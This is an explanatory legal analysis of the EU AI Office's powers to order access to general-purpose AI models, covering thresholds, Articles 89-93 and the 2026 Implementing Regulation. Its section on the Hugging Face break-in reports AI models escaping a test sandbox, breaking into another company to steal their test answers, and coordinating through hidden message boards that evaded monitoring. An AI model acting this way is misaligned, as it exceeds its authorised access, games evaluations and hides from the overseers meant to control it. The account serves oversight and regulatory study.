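# The EU AI Office's powers to demand access to general-purpose AI models built outside the EU

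## The AI Office, the models it supervises and who builds them

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through this office, can order the company behind such a model to provide access to it for evaluation. This access can include the source code and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

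US companies build most of the models concerned, and the US government has restricted foreign access to some of them. This raises the legal question of how far a regulator in Brussels can bind a company in California, and the practical question of whether it can use such a power well when the EU trails in the technology.

### A law about products, with a chapter about models

The power comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products put to a particular use. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sorts these systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and the other two levels cover lower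 risks.

The Commission's 2021 proposal followed this scheme and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the law's timetable. The Act now regulates systems by the risks of their use and models by their capabilities. A company that makes a large language model has duties for the model itself, whatever its customers do with it.

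The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did not change the start date for enforcement against model providers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. This definition contains no test a company could run, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rough one. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate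 language, or generate images or video from text.

Training compute serves as a combined proxy for a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both quadruples the compute. The Commission acknowledges that this proxy is imperfect, so what a model can actually do may bring it under the rules or exclude it, regardless of its compute. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

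The Commission interprets the word "model" as covering more than one release. It considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after launch, counts as work on the same model.

A smaller group of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, carries extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include loss of human control, cyber offence, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

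A model usually qualifies because of its capability. The Act covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) is among them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses the risk they mitigate.

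The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Its criteria include measured capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. Designation lets the Commission reach capable models that fall below the compute threshold of 10²⁵. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used for the large model does not count towards the small one's total, so a distilled model could be very capable and still stay below the threshold.

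The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. If it does not, more and more companies will cross a threshold meant for the leading developers and will then have to argue that it should not apply to them.

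### Providers and their duties

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Offering the model over the internet counts as placing it on the market, and the duties apply wherever the company is located.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

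- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see;
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

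Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the machines they run on against attack. The European Commission counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's weights or if the model copies its own weights out.

### The office and the timetable

The AI Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. An order to give access to a model is therefore legally a Commission decision, and no national authority has a parallel power. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement, with slow and uneven results.

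The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers to demand information, evaluate models (Article 92, which covers access), require changes or withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

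Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Commission applies that date to the model's whole life and does not treat later training by the same company as creating a new model, so a provider that keeps improving an old base model seems to keep the later deadline. However, the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

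### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a company could comply with them in many ways. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in more detail how to comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories of the third chapter send the AI Office a description of their safety framework and a report on each model, so the office knows a good deal about those models before it makes any formal demand.

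Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the code, in August 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, and no Chinese company is on the list.

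The European Commission has said it will treat companies that sign the Code differently from those that do not. It will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, promises them "increased trust", and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed must explain how it complies with the AI Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office will know less about what it does.

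A company that signs can still receive an access decision. Signing affects how likely this is, but only as a matter of policy stated in a non-binding document. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice for all companies, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

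### Who builds the models

The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade secrets, under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52*. An outside estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models, none later than about mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Sorted by developer and set beside the Code's signatories, they look like this:

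| Developer | Home country | Models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | Signed |
| Google | United States | 6 | Signed |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | Signed |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Not signed |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Safety and security chapter only |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | Not signed |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | Not signed |
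| Zhipu | China | 2 | Not signed |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Not signed |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | Signed |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Not signed |

US companies account for 26 of the 33 models, Chinese companies for four, and the EU for two, both from Mistral. Full signatories built 21 of the models. Ten came from companies that have signed nothing, and the Commission has told those companies to expect more demands.

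The figures are rough. Many developers disclose too little to calculate their models' compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from test scores. When it checked this method against models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found another 22 models that might be above the threshold. Its count covers models worldwide, including any not offered in the EU, and one of Meta's two models was still in training. The list is over a year old, so it omits the newest models, which the AI Office has most reason to examine. The main finding still holds, because the American lead is far too wide for errors of this size to reverse.

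Epoch AI's broader count of large-scale models gives a similar ranking, with less extreme proportions. The United States developed over half of them and China a quarter, while the EU developed 45 and the United Kingdom 42. European companies therefore build general-purpose models and are subject to Article 53, but the systemic-risk rules apply mainly to foreign companies.

### What there is to open

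An outside evaluator can ask for several different things, and a company may be relaxed about one and fiercely protective of another.

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software use a model. A program sends a question and gets back an answer, while the model stays on its owner's computers. Paying customers already have this kind of access. An evaluator might get a special version, for example with some of the safety filters off.

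A model is stored as its weights, a very large file of numbers adjusted during training. People cannot read the weights the way they read a program, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study or retrain the model without asking the company. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. For companies that keep a model secret and sell access to it, the weights are their most valuable asset.

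Source code consists of the programs that human programmers, now with much help from AI, write to prepare the data, train the model, run it and filter what goes in and out. Without the weights, the code is not a working model, but it can still reveal a great deal about how a company trains its models, which is often a trade secret.

The hosting infrastructure is the machines and supporting software on which the company runs the model for its users. It includes the logs, the access controls and any separate systems that monitor for misuse. Two companies could run identical weights on different infrastructure, and one product could be much safer than the other.

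A model's internal state is the set of intermediate numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Unlike the weights, it changes from one question to the next, and it disappears unless somebody records it, so an evaluator who wants to study it needs access to the model while it is running.

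## How a case moves from an information request to a demand for access

Before the Commission can order a company to give it access to a general-purpose AI model, it has to follow the procedure in Articles 89 to 93 of the AI Act. The articles follow the order of a typical case, from a first complaint to corrective measures, but the Commission can skip most of the steps.

| Step | Article | Must it come before an access decision? |
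|---|---|---|
| Complaint from a downstream company | 89 | No |
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | No |
| Information request | 91 | Only if the evaluation is about compliance |
| Structured dialogue | 92(7) | No |
| Consultation of the AI Board | 92(1) | Yes |
| Corrective measures or binding commitments | 93 | No, they come afterwards |

### How a case begins

The AI Office can start looking at a provider without a complaint, because Article 89 gives it the general task of monitoring whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice.

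The same article gives downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products, a right to complain, for example when a developer refuses to hand over technical information they need. The complainant must describe the facts, name the rules it thinks the developer has broken and explain why. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) ("the Implementing Regulation"), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the Commission to hear the complainant before dropping any proceedings for a fine that resulted from the complaint.

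Others can also bring matters to the office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that the Commission opened in August 2026: a complaint tool open to any person or company, a separate one for downstream providers, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. It can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission's short account mentions no alert.

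### Asking for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

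Christoph regards these requests as the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its duties. But the company writes the answers and chooses which of its test results to present, so the office learns about the model only through the company's description. An evaluation would let the office check that description against the model.

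### Talks with the company and with member states

Under Article 92(7) of the AI Act, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access. The dialogue is meant to gather more information about how the provider tests the model internally, what safeguards it has against systemic risks, and what else it does to reduce them. The office may also hold such a dialogue before requesting information or ordering corrective measures.

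These dialogues are more formal than the "technical compliance dialogues", which the office expected to intensify after August, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Under the Implementing Regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period even if the talks produce no result, as does an information request or a request for access. The total cannot normally exceed ten years.

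Before conducting an evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which consists of one representative from each member state. The Act does not require the Board's consent, so the Commission could go ahead even if a majority of governments objected. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a regular meeting, so this schedule need not delay an urgent case.

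### The two gateways

Article 92(1) allows an evaluation for two purposes, and each has its own condition.

- **Gateway (a), compliance.** The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Gateway (b), systemic risk.** The office may evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It does not have to send an information request first.

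Under gateway (b), the Commission can evaluate a model "in particular following a qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" make an alert a typical reason for an evaluation but not a condition, so the Commission can also act on a news report, an incident report or its own suspicion.

A small European developer whose model is far below the systemic-risk threshold can therefore face an evaluation only through gateway (a). If the office suspects that the developer has no proper copyright policy, it has to request information first, and a full answer may end the matter. OpenAI or Google could face an evaluation of a leading model through either gateway. Under gateway (b), the office could start one without first taking any formal step towards the company.

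The Act does not define when information is "insufficient", and companies and the Commission are likely to disagree about it. A company could argue that it answered every question, so the Commission cannot demand access on this ground. The Commission could reply that even a complete set of documents does not prove that a model behaves as described. The Commission's reading seems better, since the power to evaluate models would add little if the Commission could use it only against companies that had refused to answer. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

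The Commission might also use gateway (b) to get around the condition in gateway (a). Most duties of systemic-risk providers concern systemic risk, so the Commission could often describe a compliance check as an investigation of risk. A company could challenge such a decision in court by arguing that the Commission's stated purpose was not the real one.

Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so until then the Commission has little compliance to assess under gateway (a). Gateway (b) concerns the risk a model poses rather than its provider's compliance, so on its wording the Commission can already use it for an older systemic-risk model.

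### The access decision

Once a gateway is open, the Commission can request access to the model. Article 92(4) requires the request to state:

- its legal basis;
- its purpose and the reasons for it;
- the period within which the company must provide access;
- the fines for failing to provide it.

These requirements let the company see which gateway the Commission relies on and argue that the Commission's reasons do not support the request.

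The AI Act uses the word "request", but the European Commission's Implementing Regulation treats the request as a formal decision and adds to what it must contain. The decision must specify the model components to be accessed, the technical means and the conditions of access. Access can extend to source code and weights, but must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. A company is therefore entitled to a precise list and can object to an item unrelated to the stated purpose.

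Neither law sets a minimum period for providing access. The Commission must consider the circumstances and the company's interests when it sets the deadline, and it can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel.

The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission therefore had the power to evaluate models eight days before the detailed procedure took effect.

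### What can follow an evaluation

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to serious and substantiated concern, so access is a step toward that remedy as well as a way of collecting evidence.

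During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model may prefer to commit to measures against a systemic risk. For example, it might promise to run its most dangerous tests on machines with no internet connection. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end a case by offering remedies, without a finding that they broke the law. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

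The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its binding commitments, if the information it provided turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and does not have to evaluate the model first. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no such power, so a company that received an interim order would probably argue that the Commission cannot create that power in a regulation about procedure.

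The most severe measures are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, when asked about OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could take these measures "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

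### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 on 24 August 2026. Its requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Some summaries wrongly date the requests to 29 August, but two news reports had already described them on 26 August.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* included an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She did not name the recipients of the information requests, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a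 request.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed that number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Most of these companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The developers of the most advanced models got further questions about their duties under Article 55:

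- how they protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the questions about security included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

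The access a company gives independent testers affects how the Commission might use Article 92. If the testers already have deep access to the company's models, the Commission may be able to rely on their findings. If they have little, the Commission has a reason to seek access itself. It can also argue that deeper access is feasible if the company has already granted it to someone else.

The title "Simple request for information" uses a term from older EU law. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), the Commission can seek information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring one. A formal decision obliges the company to reply by a deadline, and the Commission can fine it for not replying. The company can challenge the decision in court.

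The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 provides for one kind of request, and the Act's wording lets the Commission fine a company that fails to comply with it. In practice, the Commission seems to have adopted the two stages anyway. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a new one, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that. The distinction probably makes no difference for gateway (a), because a simple request is still a request under Article 91. A poor answer to it should therefore be enough to open the gateway without a second request.

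### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how the gateways would work in practice. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

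OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the test, and took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Next Web reported that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test.

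Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", 高 reports. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. At worst, the office was told late. It also did not yet have, in July, the powers he wanted it to use.

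Before 2 August, the AI Office could receive OpenAI's report, because the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. It could also ask questions and invite the company to talks. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. But the office could not compel an answer, evaluate a model or fine anyone, and the scientific panel could not yet issue alerts.

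After 2 August, the Commission's route to access depended on which model it wanted to examine. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. If Sol is a systemic-risk model, as its place among OpenAI's leading models suggests, gateway (b) was available immediately. Loss of control and cyber offence are both on the Commission's list of systemic risks, and a break-in at another company is good evidence of both. The Commission could therefore have consulted the Board and ordered access to Sol in August without sending OpenAI any formal questions.

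Gateway (a) would have taken longer because the Commission would have had to ask OpenAI how it met its Article 55 duties to secure its models and report incidents, then wait for the answers and find them insufficient.

OpenAI had not released the other model, which makes it much harder to reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market (see the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*). Article 92 covers only general-purpose models, so on a literal reading neither gateway applies to such a model. However, the Commission counts later training as work on the same model, so it could argue that an unreleased model is legally the same as a released one if both come from the same pre-training run.

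Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption goes. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before release and the duty applies to models on the market. Küsters sees this as a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, take the opposite view of this case but expect that future incidents may escape the duty. Herbosch is also a member of the scientific panel. At least one of the models involved, Sol, was on the market, which supports their view of the Hugging Face case. Küsters's objection would be much stronger in a case where every model involved was unreleased.

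Even full access to Sol would have answered only some of the questions. OpenAI employees described the incident at a security conference in August, and according to Küsters's summary, much of what went wrong was in the company's own test systems. Copies of the model used an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of breaking out. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and staff noticed it only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage. When they removed the message board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. An evaluator with access to Sol could find out whether it tends to break out of a sandbox, but would have to question the company, or hold a structured dialogue about its internal testing, to find out why nobody noticed sooner. This is a good reason for the Commission to have begun with questions, though it may not have been the actual reason.

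The incident also shows how much the procedure depends on someone telling the office about an incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about this, or about another case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI maintained that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious they must be, so OpenAI may have decided that these cases did not qualify. If companies report only the most serious incidents, the office will often learn of others from outsiders and start investigating months late.

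### Whether the Commission has used Article 92

No evaluation or access decision under Article 92 is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission has sent more questions instead. By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

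That finding did not meet the condition in gateway (a), which concerns information gathered under Article 91. The companies had provided these documents outside that article, so the Commission first had to send a formal request, which it then did. If it also finds the formal answers insufficient, it can evaluate the models on the market for compliance.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of the two companies. It is one in the ordinary sense, but an information request does not open formal proceedings for a fine, and the Commission can use all its powers of inquiry before opening such proceedings.

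By November the questions had become more specific. According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That month three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations follow the information requests. They argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations.

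Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it may have begun one without saying so. A company that received an access decision could also keep the decision private unless it challenged it in court.

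## What the Commission can order a provider to open

Article 92(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company ordered to give access under this phrase alone could dispute almost everything except access to its API and source code. The Commission's Implementing Regulation therefore sets out what the phrase can cover. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS's note for providers, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July.

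### From a phrase to a list

Article 2 of the European Commission's adopted text names six kinds of access:

- access through an API;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system state, which evaluators can inspect and change while they interact with the model.

The Regulation defines none of these terms. "Internal access" probably means access to the tools and model versions that a company's staff use but its customers never see. "System state" probably covers the model's internal state and things like the company's hidden instructions to the model and the notes the model keeps during a long task.

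The March draft had much the same list. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both describe its wording, and the main changes since then are these:

| Point | Draft of March 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| General limit on access | None | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims |
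| Minimum speed and capacity | Not mentioned | The Commission may set them |
| Employee-level access | Last item on the list | Included, but not as an upper limit |
| Logging of the Commission's access | The Commission may have it disabled and removed | The Commission may have it disabled |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Compulsory |
| Provider's objections to an expert | Not mentioned | Allowed, with reasons |
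| Ending an expert's appointment | No grounds listed | Three grounds |

Employee-level access means every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association that PPC Land quotes, called this "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". Two companies with similar models could face different demands. The Commission could ask to copy the weights at a company where many engineers can do so, but under this standard it would get less access at a company where no employee can.

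The Commission resolved the inconsistency in its own favour. Under the adopted text, access may include, "but is not limited to", employee-level access, so the Commission could also ask for something no employee has, such as a tool built to record the model's internal state. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, had complained that the draft list seemed open-ended, and the final wording confirms that it is.

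The most detailed objections came from BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked the Commission to delete source code, model weights and employee-level access from the list, but the Commission kept all three. Deleting source code would have changed little, because the AI Act itself names it.

BSA also wanted evaluators to be able to inspect the system state but not change it. It argued that Article 92 is a power to evaluate, and that the draft might let the Commission alter the behaviour of a live product. The adopted text refers to changes "during interaction with the model", which suggests changes within the evaluator's own session. Evaluators commonly test a system by changing one thing inside it and watching what happens, and they can do this on a separate copy that no customer uses. But the Regulation does not require a separate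 copy, so a company that wants one has to ask the Commission to make it a condition of access.

Many companies run their models on other companies' cloud services, and BSA pointed out that they may have no legal right to give the Commission access to them. It asked the Commission to limit the infrastructure item to what the provider owns or controls, and to add a separate procedure for cloud companies. The Commission did neither. BSA thought the problem was worst for models with public weights, which may run on thousands of machines unknown to the developer. However, the problem may matter least for evaluations of these models, because the Commission can download and run them itself.

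### The terms of an order

Article 2(1) requires an access decision to list the components, means and conditions of access. The European Commission gives legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for this rule. The conditions can matter more than the component, because an order for access to weights does not have to make the provider send the Commission a copy. The Commission could, for example, order a company to let two named evaluators work with the weights of one model for six weeks on the company's own machines. BSA proposed secure environments of this kind, in which the developer keeps custody of the weights, as an alternative to weight access. The Regulation lets the Commission order weight access in this form but does not require it to.

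The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to answer) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). Without them, a company could technically comply by providing a connection too slow to be useful. For example, an evaluation with 10,000 tasks, each requiring 50 exchanges with the model, would take about six days at one exchange per second and about five weeks at ten exchanges per minute.

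Article 2(2) sets the general limit that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. AI & Partners, BSA and the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) had all asked for "necessary and proportionate" instead. A measure is appropriate if it suits its aim, but it is necessary only if no milder measure would achieve that aim. Access to a model's weights might be appropriate for finding out whether the model helps with cyberattacks, even where API access would have been enough.

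Companies can probably still object to requests that go beyond what is necessary. CCIA Europe cites Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which allows the AI Office to request only data that is strictly necessary for its work. An implementing regulation cannot lower that standard. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, also binds the Commission whether or not a regulation repeats it.

The same paragraph requires the provider to ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. Such constraints could include an automatic system that suspends the evaluators' account because their questions look dangerous, or contract terms that forbid reverse engineering. The provider has to remove them even if the Commission did not know about them when it wrote the decision. The word "materially" allows minor inconveniences, such as a security check before evaluators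 enter a building.

Article 2(4) requires the provider to give access "without undue delay" as well as within the time limit, so a provider that is ready after one week should not wait until the fourth.

### Switching off the logs

Companies normally log who uses their systems, when, and what those users do. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

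Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, it could see which dangerous questions the evaluators ask and train the model to refuse only those, so that the model would pass the test without being any safer.

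CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect a systemic-risk model against attack, and perhaps with data protection and financial rules too. BSA argued that a company without logs cannot check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members rely on AI models in insurance and pensions, warned that the Commission might damage its own case if it later takes measures against a provider, because it may have to show what its evaluators did and would have no record of it.

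The actuaries' point is the hardest to dismiss because they support strict scrutiny of models and have no models of their own to protect. The Commission could keep its own record, but Articles 2 to 4 do not require it to.

A log that nobody at the company can read during the evaluation would meet most of these concerns and leave the Commission little reason to have it switched off. The company could encrypt the log with a key that only the Commission holds, or a third party could keep the log. BSA suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that keep the logs running. The Commission did not write either suggestion into the Regulation, but a company that proposes one can point to the words "to the extent necessary".

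### Who does the testing

If the Commission appoints independent experts to test a model, Article 92(2) of the AI Act requires them to meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, which include expertise in AI and independence from any provider. Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation gives the Commission three ways to find them:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It can also use such a call to draw up a standing list, and later pick experts from that list without a further selection procedure.
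- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

The standing list and the panel matter most in an urgent case, because the Commission could appoint someone within days. CCIA Europe wanted to end direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the AI Act tasks the panel with warning and advising the AI Office, not with evaluating models. That argument is weak, because Article 92(2) expressly lets the Commission appoint evaluators "from the scientific panel". CCIA Europe's worry about impartiality is more serious, because a panel member could help to raise the alert about a model and then test the same model, and neither Article 3 nor Article 4 rules this out.

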